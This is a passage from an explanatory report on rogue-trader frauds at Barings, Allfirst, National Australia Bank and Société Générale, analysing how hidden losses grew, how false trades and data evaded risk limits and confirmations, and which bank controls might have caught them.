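Brown and Steenbeek first looked for doubling in the daily trading volume on SIMEX. Their data covered every trader there, but Leeson was big enough to affect the total. In January 1995 account 88888 traded about 90,000 Nikkei contracts, or 7.5% of the volume. If he was doubling, volume should have risen after days on which he lost money. They estimated:

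Volume = α + β × (N − B) + ε

N is the previous day's percentage change in Nikkei futures and B is the change in Japanese government bond futures. Leeson lost money when shares fell or bonds rose, so a negative N − B meant a loss for him. The coefficient β shows how volume responded, α is the base level of volume, and ε covers everything else. They estimated the equation separately for days after a positive N − B and days after a negative one.

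Between November 1994 and the collapse, each percentage point by which N − B fell below zero was followed by about 4,400 more Nikkei contracts the next day, on a base of about 25,800. This estimate was statistically significant, but the one for good days was not. Neither estimate was significant from July to October 1994. Brown and Steenbeek took the pattern as a strong sign of doubling.

A simpler possible explanation is that trading increased after any large move. The estimate after good days, though imprecise, was an extra 3,200 contracts per percentage point. The paper reports no sign of doubling in bond futures, although Leeson had a large position there too.

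Leeson's own positions are better evidence. Brown and Steenbeek used figures from the Singapore inquiry to compare the daily net position in account 88888 with its accumulated gain or loss during his last month at Barings. The position grew as the losses mounted, and Leeson's only sales were modest ones made when he was ahead. This shows that he kept adding to a losing bet, but not that he exactly doubled it each time. The figures also cover only the period when his situation was already desperate.

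Leeson may also have bought to push up the market, which is how he defends the purchases in his memoir. Prices in Singapore and Osaka differed by less than one index point on average, so his purchases barely raised the Singapore price above Osaka's, if at all. They could still have raised both, because traders who exploit price gaps between the two exchanges would have spread most of any increase to Osaka.

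Brown and Steenbeek cite Kane and DeTrask's suggestion that Barings' managers may have been gambling too, and may have known about Leeson's positions and let them grow as the only chance of avoiding disaster. The confusion in London over what the margin payments were for makes this hard to believe.

### Kerviel and Jett as counterexamples

Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale does not fit these explanations well. At the end of 2007 he was hiding a gain of about EUR 1.5 billion, so he had no loss to win back and no failing investment to justify. Prospect theory would predict caution from someone so far ahead, yet he took large new positions in January 2008. Another win could not have rescued him, because it would have left him with an even larger profit to explain. Gambling for resurrection explains only why he stayed silent, since he had made the gain through unauthorised trades and could have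 lost his job by admitting it.

Gamblers sometimes bet more freely with money they have just won. If both gains and losses can lead people to take more risk, a hidden loss is not needed to explain why a trader's bets grow.

Joseph Jett's false profits at Kidder Peabody grew for a different reason. His exchanges were not bets, so no market move could have made the profits real. He needed larger exchanges just to replace the false gains as they disappeared, much as Iguchi had to keep paying interest on bonds he had already sold. Keeping up the concealment can therefore widen the gap in the accounts even if the trader takes no more risk.

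Ambition fits Jett's case better than any of the three theories, because the false profits brought him multimillion-dollar bonuses. It was also part of Leeson's motive. According to Brown and Steenbeek, his main aim in 1993 was to produce profits in Barings' official accounts, which made him a star at SIMEX and raised his standing within the bank.

### How hidden trading starts

Leeson has said that he first used account 88888 to hide an error that could have got him fired. But Brown and Steenbeek, citing the Singapore inquiry, report that he opened the account two days after Barings' Singapore company started trading on the exchange, and that 2,051 contracts passed through it in the first month. The inspectors concluded that he could never have meant the account only for errors.

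Iguchi and Yasuo Hamanaka of Sumitomo started with genuine losses, but Jett's scheme needed no initial loss. Making it easier to admit mistakes might therefore have led Iguchi and Hamanaka to confess early, but probably not Jett.

### Early detection

Whatever the trader's motive, the loss depends heavily on how long the bank takes to find it. In the doubling example, the loss is 1 after the first bet and 1,023 after the tenth. Brown and Steenbeek report that if Barings had stopped Leeson at the end of January 1995, less than a month before it collapsed, the loss would have been about a quarter of the final figure. Barings could probably have survived a loss of that size.

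If escalation of commitment is part of the problem, banks should also have someone other than the trader decide what to do with a losing position. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the first decision and later ones to different people. A more recent replication had mixed results, according to *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of repeated experiments. Compulsory leave provides some of this separation, because the substitute who covers for the trader has no earlier decision to defend.

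### The case for and against an error amnesty

An amnesty would let traders report small errors without punishment. A bank could limit it to losses that are below a fixed amount and reported the same day, and exclude anyone who has already made a false entry. The idea follows from the "gambling for resurrection" explanation, since a trader who can report a loss and keep his job has less reason to keep betting to win the money back.

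An amnesty for traders who confess to hidden losses may change very little unless the bank checks often. Suppose a trader's job is worth 100 to him, and confessing under the amnesty leaves him with 95 because his manager will watch him more closely. If he can make only one more bet before the bank finds the loss, hiding it gives him a 50% chance of keeping his job, worth 50 on average, so he does better to confess. If he can make five bets before the next check, doubling the stake each time, hiding the loss is worth about 97, so he does slightly better by staying silent.

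Research on escalation gives only indirect support for reducing the punishment for admitting a loss. In some laboratory experiments, people escalated less when a bad outcome threatened them less. But Dunegan and colleagues found no support for reducing the risk of project failure as a remedy. Their result weakens the case for reducing punishment but doesn't settle it, because the two remedies are different.

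The main objection is that an amnesty encourages carelessness. Traders who face no penalty for mistakes have less reason to check an order before sending it. A dishonest trader could also exploit the amnesty by making 100 small unauthorised trades a year, keeping the profit on the 50 that win and reporting the other 50 as errors. His record would show only gains, and the bank would bear the losses.

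Banks can reduce this risk by recording every error, including those that make money, and lowering the trading limits of anyone who reports too many. Genuine errors, such as buying instead of selling, should produce gains about as often as losses. If a trader reports 20 genuine errors, the chance that at least 18 of them lost money is about 1 in 5,000. A bank that sees such a record should compare the trader's trades with outside records before it excuses any more errors.

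## Allfirst and National Australia Bank, 2002–2004: how risk limits were evaded

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). His value-at-risk (VaR) limit was $1.55 million, meaning that his positions were supposed to have no more than a 1% chance of losing more than that amount. By the time Allfirst discovered his fraud in February 2002, he had lost $691.2 million, yet the bank's reports had rarely shown him over the limit. In January 2004, National Australia Bank (NAB) announced that its currency options traders had also hidden large losses, which it later put at A$360 million. NAB's reports had shown the desk breaching its limits for two years, and managers had approved the breaches.

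The fullest account of the Allfirst case is the Ludwig report (Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc*, 2002), named after Eugene Ludwig, the former US bank regulator who headed Promontory. The investigators had 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they called their findings preliminary.

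### Rusnak's losses

Allfirst hired Rusnak in 1993. He told his managers that he made money from small price differences between currency options and forwards (agreements to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date). In fact he mostly used forwards to bet that the Japanese yen would rise. He lost heavily in about 1997, when the yen fell, and probably began hiding his losses then.

| Date | False assets ($ million) | Unrecorded debts ($ million) | Total loss ($ million) |
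|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 89.8 | 0 | 89.8 |
| End of 2000 | 300.8 | 0 | 300.8 |
| End of 2001 | 293.2 | 380.8 | 674.0 |
| 8 February 2002 | 291.6 | 397.3 | 691.2 |

The last total includes $2.3 million of ordinary trading losses from 2002. More than half of the loss arose in 2001, after several people at the bank had started asking about the size of his trading.

### The paired options

Rusnak created the false assets by entering two fictitious options at once. Both were "deep in the money", which means that the holder could exercise them at a large profit, so they carried large premiums. With an invented premium of $10 million, the method worked like this:

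1. He entered the sale of a put option on the yen to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore for $10 million. It expired the same day.
2. He entered the purchase of a second put from the same bank, with the same strike price and the same premium. It expired about a month later.
3. The two premiums cancelled out, so the back office did not expect any cash to move.
4. That evening the first option expired, and Allfirst's liability disappeared from its books.
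5. The second option stayed on the books as an asset worth about $10 million, which hid a real loss of that size.
6. When the second option was about to expire, he replaced it with a new pair.

Anyone who understood options could have seen that the trades made no sense. Two options with different expiry dates should normally have different premiums. The supposed buyer of the first option had also paid $10 million for it and let it lapse the same day, although exercising it would have recovered most of the money. But Allfirst had no report listing options that expired the day they were traded, and its options system did not alert supervisors when a valuable option lapsed.

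The back office was supposed to confirm every trade with the other party. Rusnak forged brokers' confirmations until September 1998, then mostly stopped, apparently because he had persuaded the employee responsible not to ask for them. He argued that a pair of trades with no net payment needed no confirmation. Agreeing also spared the employee from calling banks in Asia in the middle of the night. The employee later claimed that a meeting in early 2000 had approved skipping these confirmations. The investigators could not find anyone to support this, and the practice had begun well before 2000.

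Allfirst's internal auditors came close to finding the false options in August 2000. They checked whether staff had confirmed 25 trades, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. If auditors pick n options at random from such a book, the chance of finding at least one false one is roughly:

P = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

The chance is 50% with one option, 75% with two and about 97% with five. Four more phone calls would have taken the auditors from one option to five, but most of their sample was exchange-traded products, where missing confirmations were a much smaller risk.

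### Prime brokerage and the need for cash

Unlike Nick Leeson, who had to find cash for Barings' futures every day, Rusnak arranged to settle most of his real trades once a month, through prime brokerage accounts at Bank of America and later Citibank. A prime broker lets a client trade with other banks in the broker's name and handles the settlement. Hedge funds commonly use these accounts, but banks rarely do, and AIB's own currency traders did not.

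At the end of each day, Rusnak's trades for immediate delivery became a single forward contract between Allfirst and the broker. The broker settled the forwards in dollars on a fixed date each month and asked for no collateral in between, although most such arrangements require it daily. Allfirst's back office did not record the underlying trades. It was supposed to confirm the net result daily but did not always do so. Rusnak could therefore enter a false forward after one monthly settlement and reverse it before the next.

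Netting also made the settlements look small. In March 2000 Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a payment of more than $1 billion. AIB had this checked and learned that Citibank owed Allfirst even more, but nobody asked why one trader in Baltimore needed such large positions in both directions.

The brokers had reason to welcome Rusnak's business because they charged $8 to $10 for every $1 million they settled and earned a margin on each day's forwards. His turnover reached $25 billion in December 2001, which would have generated up to $250,000 in settlement fees if it had all gone through those accounts. AIB's chief executive, Michael Buckley, believed that people outside the bank must have helped Rusnak, according to The Irish Times' *Ludwig report on AIB scandal causes heads to roll at Allfirst*. Citigroup suspended two sales dealers after an internal review, according to FX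 Markets' *Citigroup suspends two in FX as net widens*, but the suspensions do not prove that either dealer knew about the fraud.

Rusnak still had to pay for his losses every month, and the false options brought in no money. In 2001 Allfirst began charging his trading operation for the bank funds it used. Reported currency trading revenue had risen from $6.6 million to $13.6 million, but the bank's total trading income after funding costs had risen by only about $1.1 million. His manager told him to use less of the bank's money.

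Rusnak responded by selling five real one-year options for a total of $300 million. They were so deep in the money that they worked like loans, because the buyers paid a large sum upfront and Allfirst would probably have to pay them back later. He told one of the banks that "we need to outsource our balance sheet funding". He then entered false trades that made it look as if Allfirst had bought the options back. The false trades removed from the books a debt that Allfirst still owed, which accounts for the unrecorded debts in the table.

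### How false data defeated the VaR limit

Allfirst's VaR program simulated 1,000 possible sets of exchange rates and reported the tenth-worst result. Rusnak could change the positions that went into the program, so he did not have to tamper with the program itself. The false options and the false forwards in the prime brokerage accounts looked like hedges for his real positions.

He also invented "holdover" trades, supposedly made too late in the day to be entered in the trading system. The risk-control employee who calculated VaR took these from a spreadsheet that drew on Rusnak's own computer. AIB staff later found holdovers on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. Sometimes he left the same one in place for three days. Nobody checked whether the holdovers appeared in the trading system the next day, as genuine ones would have.

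The simple VaR formula shows the effect. Suppose a trader holds EUR 100 million of a currency with a daily volatility of 1% and enters a false sale of EUR 95 million.

| | Bank's records | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Net position | EUR 5 million | EUR 100 million |
| Gross position | EUR 195 million | EUR 100 million |
| One-day 99% VaR | EUR 0.12 million | EUR 2.33 million |
| Loss if the currency falls 1% | EUR 0.05 million | EUR 1 million |

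The true risk is 20 times the reported figure. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000 would not help, because each would start from the same false position. At this volatility, a VaR limit of $1.55 million allows a net position of about $67 million. A trader who can invent offsetting trades can make a real position of any size appear to fit within that limit.

Rusnak falsified exchange rates to evade his stop-loss limit, which was meant to restrict his trading losses to $200,000 a month. A 1% error in an exchange rate changes VaR by only about 1%, but it can greatly change a day's profit or loss. If the yen fell 1%, a $100 million yen position would lose $1 million, five times his monthly limit. If the bank's records showed a fall of only 0.1%, the reported loss would be $100,000.

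Rusnak could change the rates because of a badly designed spreadsheet. A risk-control analyst wanted to download rates directly from the data provider Reuters so that nobody would have to check them by hand. Rusnak said he needed the rates to monitor his own VaR, so the analyst routed them through Rusnak's computer. In July 2000 a colleague in risk assessment wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she asked why the back office did not have its own feed, she learned that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for one.

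In early 2001 she obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro drew on a source other than Reuters. Allfirst started using a more secure download that October, 14 months after she had first noticed the weakness, but nobody checked whether Rusnak had already exploited it. The internal auditors were reassured because his current rates matched the market. AIB's experts later concluded that he had falsified rates until about April 2001, when the risk staff asked for the file.

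### How Allfirst found the false trades

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor saw two option tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. He pointed out that the options did not really offset each other, because they had different expiry dates, and by his account he ordered the employee to confirm all such trades. He did not check again until 30 January, after Allfirst's treasurer had decided to close Rusnak's positions. The supervisor then found 12 unconfirmed trades. The Asian banks that his staff called either had no record of the options or did not trade them.

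Rusnak made 12 written confirmations on his computer, saved them in a file called "fake docs" and left them on the employee's desk. The back office did not believe them and insisted on phoning the other banks. On Monday 4 February, Rusnak did not come to work.

Compulsory leave had failed to expose Rusnak earlier because Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was on holiday.

### Limits that NAB's managers did not enforce

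NAB's traders dealt in options on the Australian and New Zealand dollars against the US dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *NAB's FX Losses Lower Than Predicted*. They increased their exposure in late 2003 and lost heavily when the US dollar fell. By 12 January 2004 the desk's trading system contained false transactions with a reported value of A$185 million, according to Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of the investigation NAB commissioned from PwC. East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004) attributes the other A$175 million of the A$360 million loss to a revaluation of the desk's remaining positions.

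*Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004), an article on the World Socialist Web Site, reports that the desk had a VaR limit of A$3.25 million and that its supervisor signed off about 800 breaches of limits. According to the trade-press report *NAB publishes report on options losses*, PwC found that the traders had consistently broken their VaR limits for two years and that managers had approved the breaches without telling the chief executive.

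David Bullen, one of the four traders NAB dismissed, denied falsifying reports. According to Ansley in the New Zealand Herald, Bullen told the Australian Financial Review that the desk had been over its limits every day since October and that risk managers had signed this off daily. Bullen had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but PwC's findings support his claim that the breaches were not hidden.

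The Federal Reserve's guidance to American examiners accepts occasional breaches if a senior manager outside the trading area approves them first. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the bank regulator, found in its own investigation that NAB had no formal policy on breaches and that it was unclear who could force the desk to cut its risk, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. APRA also found the VaR figures inaccurate and withdrew NAB's permission to use its own risk model to calculate how much capital it needed. The inaccuracy may have made breaches easier to excuse, since a manager who doubts the figure can assume that the real risk is smaller, though it could just as well be larger.

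NAB had some warning, because APRA had raised concerns about risk management with its board in January 2003, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004). But currency trading was a small part of the business. APRA's chairman, John Laker, told MPs that market risk made up an average of only 1% of regulatory capital at the four largest banks, according to the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Economics, Finance and Public Administration's *Review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2004).

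### The false data at NAB

The traders also falsified records, so NAB's failure went beyond enforcement. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* reports that they entered false trades in Horizon, the options system, just before it closed the day's accounts at about 8 a.m. The traders went undetected for up to three months.

To hide a loss, a false trade needs to exist only while the system calculates the day's result. Suppose a desk has lost A$5 million, and at 7.55 a trader enters a false trade showing an equal gain. At 8.00 the system reports a result of zero. If the back office starts checking new trades at 9.00, the trader can cancel the entry before then and leave nothing to confirm. The trader would have to repeat this every morning, so a daily list of trades cancelled soon after the 8.00 calculation would reveal the pattern.

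NAB got the rates for valuing its options from third parties, but this check was no more independent than Allfirst's. At least two of the traders emailed schedules of rates to the outsiders who were supposed to supply them, according to FX Markets' *NAB "collusive broker" speculation grows*. The bank then received the traders' own figures back as if the third parties had produced them.

Junior staff eventually alerted management. The bank dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor, and several senior executives left. In her letters and statement (2004), Catherine Walter, a NAB director, disputed whether PwC's investigation had been independent of the bank. PwC's chief executive replied that APRA's separate inquiry had confirmed PwC's findings (East & Partners, *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters*, 2004).

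### Remedies for false data

Independent prices guard against false valuations, and Allfirst could have obtained them cheaply. The Ludwig report recommends that risk control check every market price directly with a market source. It also proposes a daily report of each currency's highest and lowest price, so that staff can question any trade outside that range. Neither measure would detect a fictitious trade recorded at the correct price.

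Gross limits are better at detecting false trades, because an invented sale counts towards them. The trader in the VaR example would breach a gross limit of EUR 120 million by entering the false sale. But the limit has to cover every figure used to calculate risk. Rusnak's holdovers never entered the trading system, so a gross limit based on that system would have missed them.

A bank could also count a purchase at once but let a sale offset it only after the other party confirms the sale. The EUR 95 million sale would then leave the reported VaR at EUR 2.33 million. But genuine hedges would not count until confirmed either, which would be awkward for trades that take days to confirm.

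Limits on cash use work because false trades bring in no cash to cover real losses. Allfirst set such a limit when it demanded that Rusnak use less of its money. This put pressure on him, but he escaped it by raising cash elsewhere. Suppose a desk pays $20 million to settle its losses and receives $25 million in premiums for selling options that are deep in the money. Its bank balance rises by $5 million, although it has used $20 million and taken on a large debt. A useful cash limit would therefore treat such premiums as borrowing.

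### Remedies for breaches that nobody enforces

NAB's managers already received reports of limit breaches and could approve them, so they could also have approved breaches of a new limit. An automatic stop removes that choice because the trading system rejects any order that would take the desk over its limit. Only someone outside the trading area should be able to override the stop, and only for a fixed period. Each override should be recorded and reported to senior managers.

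The system still has to let a desk reduce its risk, because a desk can breach a VaR limit without making a trade. A position of A$100 million has a VaR of A$2.33 million when daily volatility is 1%. If volatility rises to 1.5%, VaR rises to A$3.5 million, which is above the NAB desk's limit. The desk would have to sell about A$7 million of the position to get back under the limit, and a system that blocked every order would prevent that sale.

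An automatic stop would have done little at Allfirst, because it would have relied on the same false positions as the VaR report. However, staff also failed to pursue some real breaches. Rusnak exceeded a $100 million limit on trading with the Swiss bank UBS by $86 million, and staff recorded this as "trader error". The middle office and the credit department each thought the other was responsible for investigating.

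| Remedy | False data | Breach that nobody enforces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prices | Prevent false valuations | Little effect | False trades at correct prices |
| Gross limits | Count false offsets | Little effect without enforcement | Entries outside the trading system |
| Cash-use limits | Expose losses when payment is due | Help if the treasury can refuse to pay | Loans disguised as option sales |
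| Automatic stops | Fail if the positions are false | Block the trade | Managers who can override them |

APRA gave NAB until 30 April 2004 to write a formal policy on risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB’s internal controls while regulator demands changes*. *NAB to reopen options desk* reported that NAB also appointed a new head of market risk, added risk staff and changed its bonuses. By April 2005 the bank had submitted 72 of the 81 changes that APRA required, and the options desk stayed closed until that May, according to East & Partners' *NAB to reopen its FX options desk* (2005). APRA closed the last of the changes in December 2006, according to National Australia Bank's *NAB completes foreign exchange options trading remedial action program* (2006).

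A year after Rusnak's fraud at Allfirst came to light, other banks and advisory bodies were still discussing the main recommendations and had taken few concrete steps, according to *Rusnak lessons still unheeded*.

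## Société Générale, 2008: false trades that existing checks missed

John Rusnak's false options went undetected at Allfirst because the back office did not confirm them with the other banks. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale in Paris, also relied on unconfirmed trades, but he usually cancelled them before a check was due. By 18 January 2008 he had secretly bet EUR 49 billion that European share indices would rise, almost 400 times his desk's limit of EUR 125 million. The bank lost EUR 6.4 billion closing the position. He had hidden a gain of about EUR 1.5 billion from 2007, which reduced the overall loss to EUR 4.9 billion.

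Most of the detail comes from Société Générale's own inspectors, who completed their report on 20 May 2008. They could not question Kerviel's assistant about collusion because of the criminal investigation, and his former manager had left the bank. PwC relied on their findings when it reviewed the bank's controls, and did not test whether the inspectors had found every method Kerviel used.

### How Kerviel's positions grew

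Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let a client bet on a share or index while paying only part of its price. With an index at 7,500, a client might pay about 500 for a turbo with a strike of 7,000. The bank financed the other 7,000 and bought the index as a hedge. If the index rose 5%, the client's 500 became 875. If the index fell to 7,000, the turbo expired worthless and the bank sold its hedge. This business gave Kerviel an ordinary reason to trade index futures, but not to bet on the market's direction.

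Kerviel took his first significant hidden position in July 2005, about EUR 10 million of shares in the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed the position and reprimanded him informally, but missed the false trades that Kerviel started entering at about that time. Hidden positions reached about EUR 140 million in August 2006, mainly in shares. In January 2007 he began making much larger bets in index futures, where he could bet on a fall in the index with a short position or on a rise with a long one.

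| Date | Hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | EUR 850 million short |
| End of February 2007 | EUR 2.6 billion short |
| End of March 2007 | EUR 5.6 billion short |
| 30 June 2007 | EUR 28 billion short |
| 31 October 2007 | EUR 30 billion short, after closing the earlier position in August |
| 31 December 2007 | None |
| 18 January 2008 | EUR 49 billion long |

The rapid growth began just as Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007. The bank did not fill the post until 1 April. The head of Delta One, the next manager up, arranged no temporary supervision and also accepted Kerviel's reasons for not taking holidays. The desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly earnings without effectively checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading unit.

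The vacancy made the fraud easier but does not explain it. The former manager had missed the false trades of 2005 and 2006, and the hidden position grew fivefold in the three months after his successor arrived. The successor had no trading background. He checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but did not regularly look at the list of the day's trades or the tool for explaining profits and losses. The inspectors believe these would have exposed the fraud.

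Kerviel declared earnings of EUR 43 million for 2007. The inspectors traced about EUR 39 million of his hidden gain into his official accounts, where it covered a EUR 36 million loss on unauthorised share trades. They found no sign that he had taken money from the bank. But he asked for a bonus of EUR 600,000 for 2007 and obtained EUR 300,000, up from EUR 60,000 for 2006, according to the inspectors' interim findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008).

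### The 947 trades that hid positions

Kerviel hid open positions by entering false trades in the opposite direction. The inspectors counted 947, although a few may have been booking errors and the list may be incomplete.

In 620 of the false trades, Kerviel recorded futures without a real counterparty (the other party to a trade), marking 262 as "pending" and leaving the field blank in 358. Placeholders like "pending", which the bank called technical counterparties, can properly be used when a new client is not yet in the database. Trades entered under them counted in the front office's risk figures but did not reach the back office or the accounts. Staff who compared the two systems could see the difference, but when they asked about it, Kerviel cancelled the trade and entered another.

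He recorded about 200 others with ClickOptions, a wholly owned subsidiary of Société Générale. These trades needed no confirmation because they were internal. He cancelled them before or during the monthly reconciliation.

Kerviel gained time by giving his false trades distant start dates, because the bank did not try to confirm such trades until five days before they started. If a trader entered a false sale that started in 30 days, nobody would try to confirm it for 25 days. A trader who replaced the sale every 25 days would need about 15 false trades a year to hide one unchanging position. Kerviel needed more because his positions changed constantly.

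### The 115 entries that hid realised gains

Once Kerviel had closed a position, a false trade in the opposite direction would have created a new apparent risk. He therefore entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same quantity at different prices. This left the net position at zero but created a false profit or loss:

False result = quantity × (sale price − purchase price)

In one pair of false trades, Jérôme Kerviel recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at EUR 63 and selling them at EUR 53, which created a false loss of about EUR 22.7 million. The inspectors date the pair to 1 March 2007, but their monthly figures for his main portfolio include the loss in February.

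| EUR million | February 2007 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Real result | 45.0 | −27.8 |
| Solarworld pair | −22.6 | 22.6 |
| Other false trades | −21.4 | 6.6 |
| Reported result | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The pair of false trades hid about half of February's real gain. When the trader removed it in March, the reversal looked like a new gain and hid most of a real loss. As a result, the portfolio seemed to earn about EUR 1 million a month.

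ClickOptions was the supposed counterparty in most of the 115 entries, so the bank did not confirm these either and checked them only in the monthly reconciliation. A check on prices would have been quicker. After the Allfirst fraud, Eugene Ludwig's investigators had proposed a daily report of high and low prices. Such a report would have exposed at least one of the Solarworld prices as false, unless the shares had moved by almost a fifth in a single day.

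### The nine provisions

A provision is an adjustment that staff make to the front-office system's valuations to correct for errors in its models. Most provisions were for no more than a few hundred thousand euros. Kerviel used at least nine, from EUR 63 million to almost EUR 1.5 billion, to cancel out his gains. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the bank's computers did not prevent traders from doing so.

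The bank reviewed provisions only at the end of the month. Kerviel or his assistant entered and removed eight of the nine, each within a single calendar month. The other stayed in place over a month end, from 31 July to 1 August 2007, and the inspectors do not explain how it passed the review.

Kerviel's ordinary access to the bank's systems was enough to make the false entries. The inspectors found no case in which he had used someone else's login without their knowledge. In early 2008, before the inspectors' findings, the trade press reported that he had hacked into the systems. Finextra wrote that he had reportedly admitted this, and Sawyer, in *SG moves on from Kerviel*, repeated an allegation that he had used colleagues' passwords.

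### Gaps in confirmation and reconciliation

A full confirmation procedure for a private trade has these steps:

1. The trader books the trade and names the other party.
2. The back office obtains the terms directly from that party, using contact details from its own files.
3. It compares the product, quantity, price, dates and direction with the booking.
4. It follows up missing confirmations, starting with the largest, and reports them to someone outside the trading desk.
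5. If the trader cancels or changes the trade, it confirms that with the other party as well.

Société Générale checked some trades late, exempted internal trades from checks, and did not check cancellations at all. If staff had asked the other party to confirm each cancellation, they would have learned which of the original trades did not exist.

Staff also accepted documents from Kerviel himself. The inspectors found seven forged emails in which banks or brokers appeared to support his explanations. Four contained visible anomalies, such as an altered signature, but three did not. The bank's email archive had no record of Kerviel receiving any of the seven, so searching it would have exposed them all.

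Reconciliation depends on comparing both records at the same time and keeping a difference open until someone has proved the explanation. Staff at Société Générale usually found the differences, but closed each one once it disappeared. Timing also left a gap in the checks. In July 2007 staff noticed that somebody had booked a trade in one of Kerviel's portfolios before the system stored the day's figures, then cancelled it before it reached the back office, causing a EUR 250 million difference in reported earnings. Traders at National Australia Bank had used a similar gap around the close of the day's accounts.

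### The alerts and how staff closed them

The inspectors counted an alert whenever control staff exchanged emails about an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. Of these, 39 had a direct link to the fraud. Another 25 had an indirect link, meaning that many trades had contributed to the anomaly and a few of them were false. The inspectors found no link for the other ten.

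| Check that raised the alerts | Alerts | Directly linked | How staff dealt with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-office and back-office records | 10 | 9 | Accepted what Kerviel told them |
| Front-office results and the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted his explanations and corrections |
| Details of new trades | 6 | 3 | Accepted what he told them |
| Clearing, settlement and internal option records | 4 | 4 | Accepted corrections without proof |
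| Trades between group companies | 5 | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Brokers' fees | 1 | 1 | Matched the fees to invoices |
| Account balances | 7 | 0 | Matched the balances to internal data |
| Market-risk limits | 25 | 2 | Blamed recording errors and waited for the figures to return to normal |
| Exposure to individual counterparties | 2 | 2 | Did not try to understand his explanation |
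| Regulatory capital | 1 | 1 | Kept asking until they found the fraud |

The interim findings of February 2008 list 75 alerts. The inspectors later removed one about front-office and back-office records and one about internal options, and added one about market-risk limits. They also used some judgement in classifying the alerts. For example, they count the July 2007 timing alert as directly linked, although they had not tied it to a hidden position.

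Some of the alerts involved billions of euros. In May 2007 staff questioned a difference involving 74,000 futures on the DAX, the German share index, worth roughly EUR 14 billion. That spring Kerviel attributed several anomalies to turbos that had expired early. In April and again in May, staff told the head of Delta One and his superior that the explanations were inconsistent, but neither manager acted. In July staff found a trade with a face value of EUR 7 billion and a technical counterparty. Another trade matured on a Saturday.

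PwC concluded that staff confused resolving a difference between two systems with checking whether the explanation for it was true. When Kerviel cancelled a false trade, the systems matched again and staff treated the task as complete. Asking him for an explanation also gave him time to prepare a replacement trade.

The way the bank divided its back office made it harder to see a pattern. Jean-Pierre Mustier, the head of the investment bank, told Sawyer that each time Kerviel agreed to cancel a trade, he entered another in a product that a different part of the back office controlled. The 74 alerts came from a dozen checks, and procedures often did not require staff to report them to their superiors, even when the amounts were large. The support teams were also understaffed, and trading volumes had doubled in a year.

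The inspectors counted only Kerviel's alerts and gave no comparable figures for honest traders, who must also have caused many booking errors. The count can therefore make the fraud look more obvious than it was. Even so, a person who saw the front-office, accounting and subsidiary alerts together would have found false futures recurring for months in the same trader's portfolios.

### Warnings from the exchange and the cash figures

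Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, wrote to the bank twice in November 2007 about Kerviel's trading. One question concerned the purchase of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly EUR 1.2 billion, in two hours. Compliance staff passed on Kerviel's explanations, which did not fully answer the questions. His manager did not react to the size of the purchase. The bank offered Eurex a conference call in December, but Eurex did not reply.

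In its letters, Eurex did not ask about Kerviel's total volume, and the inspectors found that it had been wrong about the direction of his positions. The letters were therefore a less clear warning than Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, suggested. Finextra reported that she treated them as the most notable alarm that the bank had missed.

Cash deposits were better evidence of Kerviel's trading. Fimat, a Société Générale subsidiary, cleared the bank's Eurex trades and collected the deposits they required. From April 2007, Kerviel's trading accounted for about a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division had to provide at Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November. Fimat's daily statement gave a figure for each account, but the staff who arranged the deposits did not analyse these figures or know that one account covered only Kerviel's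 main trading unit.

In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office had to add more than EUR 500 million in cash to the deposits five times, compared with only once in all of 2007. Nobody had set a threshold that would trigger questions.

The inspectors could find no clear connection between the bank's combined margin payments and Kerviel's positions before mid-January. Large cash balances were also normal in some other Delta One units. But the unit trading German turbos, which did similar work to Kerviel's, had an average negative balance of EUR 110 million in 2007, whereas his needed about EUR 1 billion in June and July. When the head of Delta One heard that July about two loans of EUR 500 million to Kerviel's unit, he asked only whether it needed to renew them.

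Fimat also had questions in November 2007, after one of its desks began earning much more from Kerviel's business. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale, but Fimat's managers thought it was too early. Fimat had not finished the inquiry when the fraud came to light.

### The suspected help of an assistant

Segregation of duties fails when people in separate departments help each other deceive the bank. Kerviel's middle-office assistant made the first checks on his trading and reported to the operations division rather than to the traders. Other control staff took their questions to the assistant.

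The interim findings included no sign of collusion. By May the inspectors had found several indications of it:

- The assistant had entered 102 false trades with technical counterparties or ClickOptions, and 13 false share trades that hid earnings.
- He had entered seven provisions of more than EUR 50 million without obtaining a valid explanation. One of EUR 1.5 billion, in January 2008, hid the gain from 2007.
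- On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a valuation of EUR 1,464,129,513. The inspectors put the hidden gain that day at EUR 1,487 million.

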